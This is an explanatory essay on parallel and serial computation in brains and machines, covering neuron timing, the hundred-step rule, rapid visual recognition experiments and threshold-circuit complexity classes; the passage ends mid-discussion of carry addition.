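# Parallel and Serial Computation in the Brain, and the Computing Power That Intelligence Needs

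## What do "parallel" and "serial" mean, and how slow are the brain's parts?

Parallel computation carries out many operations at the same time. Serial computation carries them out one after another, because each operation needs the result of the one before. Digital computers and the human brain both mix the two. In the brain, billions of cells work at once, while deliberate thought seems to go one step at a time. The distinction bears on the old question of how much computing power a machine would need to do what a person does.

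Two tasks show the contrast. A person can recognise a friend across the street in a fraction of a second, with no sense of having worked anything out. Multiplying 347 by 86 without pencil and paper takes the same person about half a minute, and the answer is often wrong. A pocket calculator does the multiplication instantly, though it cannot recognise anyone. A person usually works out 347 × 80 = 27,760, remembers that while working out 347 × 6 = 2,082, and then adds the two to get 29,842.

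### Work, depth and width

Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, regardless of the method. This total number of elementary operations is called the *work*.

The obvious method is to keep a running total, adding the second number to the first, then the third to that sum, and so on. Each addition needs the previous total, so the longest chain of operations that depend on one another, called the *depth*, is also 1,023. The running total therefore takes the same time on one processor, two, or infinitely many (Zadeh and Santucci, 2017, *CME 323*, Stanford lecture notes).

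We can instead add the numbers in pairs. The first round has 512 additions, none of which depends on the result of another, so 512 processors can do them all in the same step. That leaves 512 numbers, which take 256 additions in the next round, then 128, and so on down to one addition in the tenth round. The work is still 1,023 additions, but the depth has dropped to 10 steps. The *width* is the number of operations done in the same step, and it shrinks from 512 in the first round to 1 in the last.

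Depth is the fewest steps a method needs with unlimited processors. Blelloch, Dhulipala and Sun (2023), in *Introduction to Parallel Algorithms*, also divide work by depth to estimate how many processors a computation can usefully employ. The estimate is one processor for the running total and about 102 for the pairs.

Nobody has unlimited processors, and a result known as Brent's bound covers the realistic case. If a method has work W and depth D, then p processors can finish it in a time of at most

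D + (W − D)/p

steps. The proof, which Harvey Mudd College's *Timing Analysis for Parallel Applications* sets out, goes round by round. A round with s operations takes s/p steps, rounded up, because some processors may have nothing to do in the last of those steps. Rounding up costs at most (p − 1)/p of a step per round. Add the rounds together and the bound drops out.

With 100 processors, adding the 1,024 numbers takes at most 10 + 1,013/100 steps, or about 20. The pairing method takes exactly 18: six steps for the first round, three for the second, two for the third, and one for each of the remaining seven. Mixing the two methods reduces this to 17. Each processor first keeps a running total of its own ten or eleven numbers, which takes ten steps, and then the 100 totals go through seven rounds of pairing. The first hundred processors cut the time from 1,023 steps to about 20, but a million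 processors could only cut it to 10.

Depth is a property of a method, and a different method for the same problem may be much shallower. For example, an arithmetic expression with deeply nested brackets may take a very long chain of steps to evaluate in the order the brackets give. *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (Brent, 1974), the paper behind the bound's name, proved that with enough processors the time need only grow with the logarithm of the expression's length. This holds for any expression built from addition, multiplication and division, however deeply its brackets are nested. So the fact that people do a task in many steps is weak evidence that the task needs many steps.

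### Neurons and weighted sums

The brain's processors, if that is the right word, are neurons, which are cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, gives roughly this account of how they work. A neuron receives signals mostly on its dendrites, which branch from the cell body, and sends them along a single long fibre, the axon. When the voltage across the cell's outer membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, and a brief electrical pulse, called a *spike*, runs down the axon to its many endings.

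Each ending meets another cell at a *synapse*. An arriving spike can make the ending release chemicals, which drift across a narrow gap and open channels in the receiving cell. This pushes the receiving cell's voltage slightly towards or away from its threshold. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected size and direction of the push in one number, the weight of the synapse. Weights change with the past activity of both cells, and neuroscientists think these changes underlie much of learning.

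In this picture, a neuron computes a *weighted sum* by multiplying each input by its weight and adding up the products. Suppose three neurons feed a fourth through weights of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3, and the fourth fires when the sum reaches 0.7. If only the first two fire, the sum is 0.9 and the fourth neuron fires. If all three fire, the sum is 0.6 and the fourth does not fire.

To compute a weighted sum of 1,024 inputs, a digital machine must do 1,024 multiplications and then the same 1,023 additions as before, so the work is 2,047 and the depth is 11. In a neuron, currents from the synapses flow into the same cell and their effects on the voltage combine as they arrive, so there is no separate adding stage. Many neurons that read the same inputs, each with its own weights, compute many weighted sums in parallel.

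Mathematically, that is multiplying a matrix by a vector. Harvey Mudd College uses this example to show that Brent's bound leaves out the time needed to move data. If each of n processors already has one row of an n × n matrix, the multiplication takes time proportional to n instead of n². But if one processor first has to hand out the rows, that takes time proportional to n², which cancels the gain unless the same matrix is used many times. The brain has an advantage here because its weights are already stored in the synapses that use them.

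The weighted sum is a simplification, and nobody knows exactly how much it misses. Carlsmith lists several other ways brain cells influence one another, including direct electrical contacts and chemicals that spread through whole regions. He also notes that as of 2020 no one had built a simulation of the worm *C. elegans* that behaved like the real animal across a wide range of situations, even though the worm has only 302 neurons and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986.

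### The brain's basic numbers

Most accounts give the human brain 86 billion neurons. That number comes from a 2009 study of four male brains, and *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) shows that so small a sample is consistent with an average anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. A later study used the same technique on five elderly women's brains and found an average of 67 billion, with a range of 61 to 73 billion. No one has a clear explanation for the gap, but the uncertainty matters little for comparisons in powers of ten. About 16 billion of the 86 billion neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*.

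Synapse counts are less precise. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* gives about 100 trillion spines (the small knobs on dendrites where most excitatory synapses sit) in the human cortex, or about 6,000 for each of its 16 billion neurons. It also says that a single large cortical neuron can form around 30,000 synapses. Other estimates that Carlsmith collects include 240 trillion synapses for the cortex and about 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. A total can also be twice too high if each synapse is counted once for each of the two neurons it connects, and *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves its total for this reason. These estimates support a range of roughly 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, but not a more precise figure.

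Firing rates vary even more, and here the choice of figure matters. A spike lasts about 2 milliseconds, and some neurons fire 500 times a second or faster, according to *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*. Averages are far lower:

- Many authors simply assume about 5 spikes a second.
- Granule cells in the cerebellum, which that paper counts as half of all the brain's neurons, fire spontaneously about once every two seconds.
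- One analysis of the energy available to primate cortex found that it could sustain only 0.16 spikes a second per neuron, or one every six seconds.

A small minority of neurons fires most of the spikes, and some neurons hardly fire at all. Recordings are a poor guide to the average firing rate because experimenters tend to find the more active cells. *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception* uses recordings of auditory cortex neurons that fire about 25 times a second at baseline and have a maximum rate of at least 150 times a second, but warns that such samples over-represent large, active cells. Carlsmith thinks that many older estimates of the brain's computing power assumed average firing rates that were too high.

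The speed of a chain of neurons also depends on three delays, for which textbooks usually give round figures. A signal takes roughly half a millisecond to a millisecond to cross a chemical synapse. A cortical neuron adds up inputs over about 10 to 20 milliseconds before their effect leaks away, although strong inputs that arrive together can trigger a spike sooner. Signals travel at about a metre a second or less along the thinnest nerve fibres, and at around 100 metres a second along the thickest, which have a fatty insulating sheath. At 10 metres a second, a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel 10 centimetres across the brain. In total, each link in a chain of neurons takes about 10 milliseconds, give or take a factor of two or three.

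### The same numbers for chips

A processor's clock rate is the number of ticks per second that pace its operations. Zadeh and Santucci recount that clock rates used to double every few years, until at around 3 gigahertz (3 billion ticks a second) chips could no longer shed the heat. Manufacturers then turned to parallelism, putting more processing cores on each chip. Makers of graphics chips, from which AI chips descend, went furthest, using thousands of simple cores that all perform the same operation on different data.

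We can compare such machines by how many floating-point operations they perform per second, written FLOP/s. A floating-point operation, or *FLOP*, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored as significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. FLOP/s equals the clock rate times the number of operations per tick, and the number per tick can be very large.

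The chip figures below are peak values, rounded from manufacturers' specifications. The desktop processor is a 16-core model from 2024. The AI chip is Nvidia's H100 from 2022, which newer chips outperform.

| | Human brain | Desktop processor | AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | about 10 milliseconds per link in a chain of neurons | about 0.2 nanoseconds per tick | about 0.55 nanoseconds per tick |
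| Rate | under 1 to about 5 spikes a second on average; 500 or more at peak | about 5 billion ticks a second | about 1.8 billion ticks a second |
| Parts that can work at once | 60–100 billion neurons; 100 trillion or more synapses | about 1,000 FLOPs per tick | about 540,000 FLOPs per tick |
| FLOP/s | disputed | about 5 × 10¹² | about 10¹⁵ |

The AI chip has a slower clock than the desktop but does about 200 times as many FLOP/s, partly because its figure is for 16-bit numbers and the desktop's is for 32-bit ones. Carlsmith put Nvidia's V100, an earlier AI chip, at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The H100 does ten times as much with a clock only about a fifth faster. Clock speed alone is a poor measure of a chip's computing power because it leaves out how many operations the chip does at once.

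FLOP/s is also an incomplete measure, because it counts the operations a chip could do each second if all its arithmetic units were always busy. If an H100 adds 1,024 numbers one at a time to a running total, nearly all of its units sit idle, since each addition needs the previous result. Memory can also be the limit. Carlsmith mentions that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich couldn't store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights in his brain simulation, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

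The brain's entry in the last row is left open because converting spikes into FLOPs requires assumptions that experts dispute, and published estimates differ by many powers of ten. A desktop processor ticks about 50 million times in the time a signal takes to pass from one neuron to the next. But the brain has roughly 200 million synapses for every operation the AI chip can do in one tick. A synapse is only loosely comparable to an arithmetic unit, however, and most synapses are quiet at any given moment.

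Both of the tasks from the beginning use these same slow cells. Multiplying 347 by 86 on paper takes six products of single digits and a few additions, while recognising a face means interpreting an image that is never quite the same twice. Why, then, does the brain recognise a face in a fraction of a second but need half a minute for the multiplication?

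## How can slow neurons recognise a face in a fraction of a second?

The brain can recognise a face quickly because it needs few steps in a row, and millions of neurons work at the same time in each step. In one step, a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, which can number in the thousands. Experiments suggest that spotting an animal or a face takes roughly ten to fifteen steps, and recognising a familiar person takes perhaps thirty.

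### Adding on a membrane

A neuron's outer membrane is a thin insulating layer with salty fluid on both sides, so it stores electric charge much as a capacitor does. When a spike opens channels at a synapse, charged atoms flow through them and change the charge on the membrane. Suppose a spike at synapse number i moves an amount of charge qᵢ. If many synapses act within the same few milliseconds, their charges add, and the voltage changes by

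ΔV = (q₁x₁ + q₂x₂ + … + qₙxₙ)/C

Here C is the membrane's capacitance, and each x is 1 if a spike arrived at that synapse and 0 otherwise. Writing wᵢ for qᵢ/C turns the formula into a weighted sum. Synapses that push the voltage away from the threshold have negative weights.

The time a neuron has to add its inputs before the charge leaks away depends mainly on its membrane's resistance and capacitance, not on how many synapses are active. A neuron therefore takes about as long to add 10,000 inputs as 10, whereas a digital machine that adds in pairs needs 14 rounds for 10,000 inputs and 4 for 10.

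The formula is an idealisation. Inputs at the far ends of the dendrites reach the cell body weaker and a few milliseconds late. A membrane with thousands of open channels also leaks faster, so each extra input adds a little less. Some dendrites also do nonlinear computations of their own. But none of this makes the time a neuron takes grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

A neuron also doesn't have to fetch its weights from memory, because they are stored in the synapses that use them. The computer scientist Jerome Feldman points out in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (1986) that almost all the hardware in an ordinary computer is passive memory, which sits idle until the processor reads it. In the brain, the weight is a physical property of the synapse, such as how many channels open when a spike arrives, so the synapse applies the weight as the signal passes through.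 The psychologist David Rumelhart, in *The Architecture of Mind*, describes knowledge of this kind as built into the processor. He adds that in some parts of the brain a single neuron has as many as 100,000 inputs.

A drawback of this arrangement is that each weight can be used only at its own synapse. A computer can store one set of weights and apply it to every part of an image in turn. To look for the same thing in a hundred places at once, the brain needs a hundred neurons, each with its own copy of the weights.

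### A weighted sum as a pattern match

A single neuron can detect a vertical edge with the bright side on the left in a patch of an image three rows high and two columns wide. Each of the six points has one input, which fires if the point is bright. The three left-hand inputs have a weight of +1 each, the three right-hand inputs have a weight of −1 each, and the neuron's threshold is 2.

| What is in the patch | Left column | Right column | Weighted sum | Does the neuron fire? |
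|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical edge, bright on the left | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | Yes |
| The same edge with one point missing | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Horizontal edge, bright at the top | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | No |
| Uniform bright patch | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | No |

The weights are a stored pattern, and the sum measures how well the input fits it. Each bright point adds one to the sum if it is in the right place and subtracts one if it isn't. The uniform patch has more bright points than any other patch in the table but scores zero, because half of them are in the wrong place. The threshold sets how many points can differ from the stored pattern with the neuron still firing.

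The same holds for any number of inputs. If we treat the weights and the inputs as two arrows in a space with one dimension per input, the weighted sum equals the product of the arrows' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. For arrows of fixed length, the sum is largest when they point the same way. A neuron with 10,000 synapses therefore compares its input with a stored pattern of 10,000 values in a single step.

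### From edges to faces

A single weighted sum of the points in an image could not recognise a friend. If the friend takes a step to the left, every bright point moves and the weights no longer match the image. The edge detector has the same problem, since it only responds to an edge in one place.

A second layer of neurons can fix this. Suppose twenty vertical-edge detectors with the same weights cover twenty neighbouring patches, and all of them feed one second-layer neuron through weights of 1. If that neuron has a threshold of 1, it fires when there is a vertical edge anywhere in the region. Another neuron can do the same for horizontal edges. A third-layer neuron that receives both signals through weights of 1, and has a threshold of 2, fires only if both kinds of edge are present, as they are at the corner of a box. Later layers can repeat this, with some neurons responding to *any*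 of several features and others only to *all* of them. They might combine corners and curves to detect eyes and mouths, and then detect a face from the arrangement of those.

Each layer adds about 10 milliseconds, whether it has ten neurons or ten million. A chain of ten layers takes about a tenth of a second.

In broad outline, signals from the eye reach the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head, then pass through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex, on the lower side of the brain. Anatomists call this route the ventral stream. *Animal Detection in Natural Images* notes that neurons in V1 respond best to simple features such as oriented edges, while neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, only a few synapses later, respond differently to different faces. In 2007, Serre and colleagues modelled the ventral stream as a one-way hierarchy. According to *Unveiling Secrets of Brain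 Function With Generative Modeling* (2024), the model matched both the responses of neurons along the route and people's accuracy at quickly judging whether a picture contained an animal.

The brain is too small to use one very wide layer with a neuron for every possible pattern. About a million fibres leave each eye, and Feldman calculates that a separate neuron for every possible line between two points on the retina would take about 10¹² neurons, more than ten times as many as the brain has. A hierarchy needs far fewer neurons because many patterns can share the same edge detectors. There are also patterns that no single weighted sum can pick out, however many inputs it has.

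### Why noise does little harm

Neurons are unreliable. The same picture can make the same cell fire a different number of spikes each time, and a spike that reaches a synapse often fails to release any neurotransmitter. But a weighted sum of many such inputs is much more reliable than any one of them.

Suppose a neuron adds up n inputs of equal weight, each with an average size m and random variation s. The average of the sum is n × m. If the inputs vary independently, their errors partly cancel, and the variation of the sum is only s × √n. As a fraction of the total, the error is

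s/(m√n)

so it shrinks as the number of inputs grows. For example, suppose each spike has an even chance of getting across its synapse. Of 10 spikes, about 5 get across, give or take 1.6, which is an error of 32%. Of 10,000 spikes, about 5,000 get across, give or take 50, which is an error of 1%.

This depends on the errors being independent. If every pair of inputs has a correlation of c, the error cannot fall below (s/m)√c, however many inputs there are. In the example, a correlation of 0.01 would keep the error at about 10% even with 10,000 inputs. A pattern match can still tolerate that error if it leaves some room around its threshold.

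### The hundred-step rule

In the 1980s, Feldman turned the slowness of neurons into an argument about how the brain must work. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, start from the fact that people can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. Neurons have a basic computing speed of a few milliseconds. If we take that as 5 milliseconds, there is time for

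500 / 5 = 100

steps in a row. The best artificial intelligence programs of the day were much less general and took millions of steps. Feldman and his colleagues called this the hundred-step rule and described it as "a major constraint on any computational model of behavior".

The number is rough. At 10 milliseconds per link, a more typical figure for the cortex, half a second allows 50 steps. Some of those steps are needed to move the mouth or the hand, so fewer are left for recognition. The rule also applies only to quick tasks, because half a minute of mental arithmetic allows thousands of steps.

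Feldman used the limit to rule out the idea that the brain runs a stored program the way an ordinary computer does. Such a computer reads an instruction, decodes it, fetches the data, does the operation and stores the result. If each of these five stages took just one neuron step, a hundred steps would allow only twenty instructions.

He also concluded from the same timings that one neuron cannot pass another a description of a face. A neuron that fires 100 times a second can send only about five bits of information, enough for one letter of the alphabet. The detail must lie in which neurons connect to which, so Feldman and others called their models *connectionist*.

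### How long recognition takes

Half a second includes the time taken to respond, so it is a poor measure of how long vision takes. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, tried to separate the two. They showed people new photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked them to respond only if the picture contained an animal. People got 94% right. Electrodes on the scalp recorded different brain activity for pictures with and without an animal about 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared. People typically respond by hand in such tasks at around 450 milliseconds, so most of the reaction time comes after this difference appears.

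Johnson and Olshausen argued that the early difference might reflect simpler contrasts between the two sets of photographs, such as texture, rather than the animals themselves. VanRullen and Thorpe had tried to rule this out by swapping the target category, so that the same pictures were targets in one test and non-targets in another. They found that simple features could not explain the differences from 150 milliseconds onwards, but the dispute continued.

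Eye movements avoid the problem, because an eye movement in the right direction shows that the brain has already used some information from the picture. Kirchner and Thorpe (2006), in *Ultra-rapid object detection with saccadic eye movements*, flashed two scenes side by side for 20 milliseconds and asked 15 people to look towards the one with an animal. The participants chose correctly 90.1% of the time, with a median reaction time of 228 milliseconds. To find the fastest responses that were better than guesses, the researchers sorted the eye movements by reaction time into 10-millisecond bins. The first bin with significantly more correct movements than wrong ones was at 120 milliseconds. Setting the eyes in motion takes about 20 to 25 milliseconds, which leaves 95 to 100 milliseconds for vision.

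The 120-millisecond figure comes from pooling all 15 people. Their individual minimums averaged 150 milliseconds and went up to 230, and Kirchner and Thorpe attributed most of the spread to differences in deciding and moving. They also checked whether people could have used brightness, contrast or similar cues. When they removed pictures until the two sets no longer differed on any of their measures, accuracy was 90.5% and the median reaction time was 230 milliseconds, both practically unchanged.

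Practice does not seem to shorten the process. Kirchner and Thorpe's participants were no faster with pictures they had seen many times than with new ones. In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization* (2001), Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues trained people on a set of photographs for three weeks and found that they categorised new scenes just as fast as the familiar ones. The researchers concluded that the number of processing stages cannot be reduced.

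Spotting an animal is easier than saying which animal it is, however. Based on the response times of neurons in monkeys, Kirchner and Thorpe suggest that the fastest eye movements may depend on V4 or even earlier areas and bypass the inferotemporal cortex, an idea they themselves call provocative.

In *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, Hung, Kreiman and colleagues (2005) looked directly at how soon the brain has more detailed information. They recorded spikes at more than 300 places in the inferotemporal cortex of two monkeys while the animals looked at 77 pictures, which fell into eight groups such as faces, foods and vehicles. They trained a computer program to tell from the spikes what the monkey was looking at. The program computed a weighted sum for each possible answer and chose the answer with the largest sum.

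| | 100 recording sites | 256 recording sites | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the 8 groups | 81% | 94% | 12.5% |
| Which of the 77 pictures | 49% | 72% | 1.3% |

These results use the spikes between 100 and 300 milliseconds after the picture appeared. But the spikes in a single 12.5-millisecond slice, at 125 milliseconds, were enough to identify the picture's group correctly 70% of the time. In that slice, the average site produced only 0.18 spikes, or about 46 across all 256 sites.

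Accuracy also dropped by less than 10% when the pictures changed size or position, even though the program had learned each one at a single size and position. Hung and colleagues note that V1 also responds differently to different objects, but that a readout from V1 would not carry over to new positions in this way. Most of the computation needed for recognition is therefore done by the time the signals reach the inferotemporal cortex, and one more neuron with the right weights could complete it.

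The program also performed well when Hung and colleagues removed many of the neurons or spikes from the data. This fits the argument about noise but does not fully test it, because they mostly recorded the sites at different times and combined them as if they were independent, so noise shared between neurons would not have shown up. The experiment also shows only that the information is available at that moment, and the brain may use it differently or not at all.

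### Counting the stages

At about 10 milliseconds per link in a chain of neurons, these times translate into very few steps:

| Measurement | Time after the picture appears | Links in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Thorpe, Fize and Marlot: scalp signals differ | 150 ms | 15 |
| Hung and colleagues: spikes reveal the group, in monkeys | 125 ms | 12 or 13 |
| Kirchner and Thorpe: fastest reliable eye movements, minus the time to start them | 95–100 ms | about 10 |

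The anatomy supports a similar figure. Hung and colleagues estimate that the forward route from the retina to the front of the inferotemporal cortex has at least eight synapses. If signals cross eight synapses in 125 milliseconds, each stage takes about 16 milliseconds. With more synapses, each stage would take less time.

Neurons hardly have time to fire twice. A neuron that fires 100 times a second, which is fast for the cortex, produces one spike every 10 milliseconds. *The power of the feed-forward sweep*, a review of this evidence, estimates that each neuron involved contributes no more than one or two spikes. The next stage therefore cannot rely on how fast a particular neuron is firing, and has to take a weighted sum of single spikes from many neurons at once.

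People detect faces even faster than they detect animals. In *Fast saccades towards faces*, which used the same two-picture task, the earliest reliable eye movements towards a face came after only 100 to 110 milliseconds. Recognising whose face it is takes longer. *Fast and Famous* reports that recognising a known face takes about 100 milliseconds longer than categorising an object, and *How Fast is Famous Face Recognition?* reports that it takes about 190 milliseconds longer than deciding whether a picture shows a human. If we add these to the 150 milliseconds from the scalp recordings, recognising a friend takes roughly 250 to 340 milliseconds, or 25 to 34 links.

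That sum is crude because the extra time is estimated from people's reaction times, which may include slower decisions as well as slower vision. Recognising a familiar face may take longer because it requires areas beyond those that handle categories, with the same kind of processing in each. Signals may also go back and forth between areas. Either way, the total is well within Feldman's hundred steps.

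### Two objections to the rule

The hundred-step rule persuaded many people that the mind could not work like a conventional computer program. The philosopher Ron Mallon gives two reasons to be careful in his lecture notes on the argument.

His first objection is that the number of steps depends on what we count as one. Clicking a "print" button might count as one step or as thousands, since the computer has to print every letter. Feldman can answer this because he defines a step physically, as the time one neuron takes to respond. If dendrites turn out to compute more than a simple weighted sum, each step does more, but the number of steps in half a second stays about the same.

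The objection is stronger against the comparison with computer programs. A neuron with 10,000 inputs does the equivalent of up to about 20,000 multiplications and additions in one step, so a hundred steps of a *single* neuron could correspond to about two million digital operations. Feldman's hundred steps are the depth of the brain's computation, whereas the programs' millions of steps were their total work, since they ran one operation at a time. Those programs might also have had a small depth if someone had run them on enough processors.

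Mallon's second point is that symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules for handling symbols such as words, can also run in parallel. For example, a program could compare a word with every entry in a dictionary at the same time. Feldman's own models illustrate this. One network that he and his colleagues describe interprets "Bob threw a ball" and has separate units for "ball" as a sphere and "ball" as a dance. If the sentence continues "for charity", the dance unit gains strength and weakens the sphere unit. This weakens the unit for "threw" in the sense of "propelled", since nobody can propel a dance. The units stand for words, meanings and grammatical roles, as the symbols in a conventional program would, but they all act at once.

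Both objections seem right, so the rule is narrower than its supporters sometimes claimed. It excludes any account of fast recognition that needs thousands of neuron steps in a row, but we cannot infer from it whether the brain uses symbols or how much total computation it does.

### Feedback

This account has so far left out the many loops in the ventral stream. Neurons connect to others in the same area, and later areas send signals back to earlier ones. The timing evidence led many researchers to think that these loops were too slow to matter for quick recognition. Fabre-Thorpe concludes in *The characteristics and limits of rapid visual categorization* that people's fastest responses must rely mainly on the first forward sweep of signals from the eye to the inferotemporal cortex.

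In *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical…*, Kar and colleagues (2019) tested whether this holds for harder pictures. They showed 88 people and two monkeys 1,320 images, each containing one of ten kinds of object. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, and the viewer then chose between two objects. They also gave the images to AlexNet, an artificial neural network with eight layers and no loops. Both the primates and AlexNet did well on 149 "control" images, but the primates did much better than AlexNet on 266 "challenge" images.

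They then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' inferotemporal cortex and used weighted sums, as Hung and colleagues had, to read out the object from each 10 milliseconds of activity. For each image, they noted when the readout became as accurate as the monkeys. The median time was 115 milliseconds for the control images and 145 for the challenge images.

The neurons began to respond to both kinds of image at practically the same moment, so late signals did not cause the 30-millisecond delay. The delay was still about 24 milliseconds after Kar and colleagues equalised the images' contrast and other basic properties, and about 28 milliseconds when the monkeys looked at the images without doing a task. AlexNet's internal activity predicted about 44% of the variation in the neurons' early responses but less than 20% of the variation in later ones. So a forward sweep seems to produce the early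 response, and something else happens afterwards.

In another test, a scrambled image appeared immediately after each picture, which researchers think disrupts feedback but leaves the first sweep intact. The scrambled image hurt recognition of the challenge images more than that of the control images when the picture had been visible for 34 to 167 milliseconds. At 267 milliseconds the difference disappeared, presumably because the feedback loops had time to finish.

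This is strong evidence that hard images need extra processing, but less direct evidence that the processing happens in loops. Kar and colleagues did not switch off any feedback connections, and a longer route through more areas, with no loops, could also take an extra 30 milliseconds. They call loops the simplest explanation and leave open which loops are involved.

Their comparison of artificial networks shows why loops and extra layers are hard to tell apart. Networks with more than 20 layers and no loops predicted the late responses better than eight-layer networks did, and so did a four-layer network with loops. Running a loop three times does the same computation as passing through three layers with identical weights. A loop needs fewer neurons because it reuses them, but it takes just as many steps. At 10 milliseconds per link, the delay for the challenge images is about three extra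 steps, for a total of about 15.

Feedback is therefore consistent with the hundred-step rule, which Feldman never took to mean a single sweep. One of his main examples was the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations as you look at it. He and his colleagues modelled this with a network of 26 units for the corners, the lines between them and the two possible cubes. Units that fit together strengthen each other and units that conflict suppress each other, so the network settles on one consistent interpretation after several rounds of signals back and forth. People see the flip in less than half a second, which leaves time for dozens of rounds.

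Loops seem to matter most when part of the object is missing or hidden. *Beyond core object recognition* measured the magnetic fields of people's brains and found that information about fully visible objects appeared after 79 milliseconds and peaked at 140. It attributes the recognition of partly hidden objects to recurrent processing (processing in loops). Kirchner and Thorpe suggest that consciously perceiving an object, and separating it from its background, may need feedback that comes after the first sweep.

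More recent work has moved further from the single sweep. *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass* (2026) presents evidence that the ventral stream's encoding of an image changes over time. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) used a network without loops to study how similar faces look to people. It describes adding loops as an important next step, partly because they might explain how the brain switches from detecting a face to identifying it.

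*The dominance of feedback mechanisms for perception in the central visual field* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that feedback dominates perception at the centre of gaze. This need not conflict with the eye-movement experiments, because the animals in those appeared off to one side. People usually look straight at a face to see whose it is, so feedback may play a larger part in recognising a friend than in noticing that someone is there.

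## Which problems need a long chain of steps on any machine?

A network of idealised neurons can multiply two numbers in three layers, however many digits they have, so multiplication does not need a long chain of steps. Some other problems seem to need a long chain on any machine, although nobody has proved it. To tell the two kinds apart, computer scientists count the layers of simple units a problem needs and look at how fast that number grows as the input gets longer.

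### Circuits of idealised neurons

A *threshold gate* is the simplified neuron of the last section, with 1 for a spike and 0 for no spike. A *threshold circuit* is a network of these gates without loops. In *Optimal Depth Neural Networks for Multiplication and Related Problems*, Siu and Roychowdhury measure a circuit's time by its depth (the number of layers) and its hardware by its size (the number of gates).

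A single threshold gate cannot recognise some very simple patterns. For example, no choice of weights makes it output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Each weight would have to reach the threshold by itself, and the threshold would have to be above zero so that the gate outputs 0 when both inputs are 0. The two weights together would then exceed the threshold, so the gate would also output 1 when both inputs are 1.

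Two layers are enough even to tell whether the number of 1s among n inputs is odd (their *parity*), which is the general version of this problem. The first layer has n gates, and gate k outputs 1 if at least k of the inputs are 1. The output gate has a threshold of 1 and weights of +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on. If five inputs are 1, the first five gates output 1, and the output gate's sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so it outputs 1. If six inputs are 1, the sum is 0, so it outputs 0. Siu and Roychowdhury credit Saburo Muroga with showing in 1959 that n + 1 gates in two layers can compute any function that depends only on how many inputs are 1.

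Ordinary logic gates do much worse than weighted sums. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if any of them is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. With any fixed number of layers, the number of these gates needed to compute parity or to multiply grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so using weighted sums saves layers.

Threshold circuits are a natural model of layers of neurons because each gate adds any number of inputs in one step and all the gates in a layer work at once. According to *Constant-Depth and Subcubic-Size Threshold Circuits for Matrix Multiplication* (2020), chips built to imitate neurons are all essentially threshold circuits in hardware. Threshold circuits can also tolerate noise. Hajnal, Maass and colleagues proved in *Threshold circuits of bounded depth* that, with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of gates, unreliable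 threshold gates can compute everything that reliable ones can, whereas unreliable AND, OR and NOT gates can compute very little reliably in a fixed number of layers.

The model leaves out the brain's loops, though, so a threshold circuit of fixed depth can represent one sweep of signals through the brain but not half a minute of thought. It also leaves out other features of the brain, such as any extra computation in the dendrites. Real neurons have no common clock, and the exact time of a spike can matter. A gate can have as many inputs as the problem requires and weights of any precision, whereas a neuron has a limited number of imprecise synapses.

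### TC0, NC and P

Complexity theorists group problems into classes by how the required size and depth grow with n, the length of the input in binary digits (*bits*). Three of these classes matter here.

*TC0* is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. More precisely, a problem is in TC0 if there are constants d and c such that, for every n, a threshold circuit with at most d layers and at most about nᶜ gates gives the right answer for every n-bit input.

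*NC* contains the problems that many processors can solve very fast. A problem is in NC if circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with at most two inputs each can solve it with depth that grows no faster than about (log n)ᵏ and a number of gates that grows no faster than about nᶜ, where n is the number of input bits and k and c are constants. For an input of a million bits, log₂ n is about 20 and its square is about 400.

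*P* contains the problems that an ordinary computer, working one step at a time, can solve in a reasonable time. "Reasonable" here means at most about nᶜ steps for an input of size n, where c is a constant that depends only on the problem.

Theorists call bounds of the form nᶜ *polynomial*. This is a generous standard for "reasonable", since n¹⁰ steps would be hopeless in practice, but it excludes exponential growth such as 2ⁿ. At n = 266, 2ⁿ already exceeds 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. For TC0 and NC, the usual definitions also require *uniformity*, meaning that one simple program can produce the circuit for any n.

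Every problem in TC0 is also in NC, because a circuit of two-input gates can replace each threshold gate with depth proportional to log n. Every problem in NC is also in P, because a single processor can evaluate the gates one after another. A problem is *inherently serial* if it is in P but not in NC.

### Adding without waiting for the carry

Adding two numbers looks serial, because a carry can travel from column to column. In 4,738 + 5,267, the units add up to 15, so 1 carries to the tens. The tens add up to 9, and the carry makes them 10, so 1 carries to the hundreds. The same happens in the hundreds and thousands, giving 10,005. Engineers call a circuit that works this way a *ripple-carry adder*.

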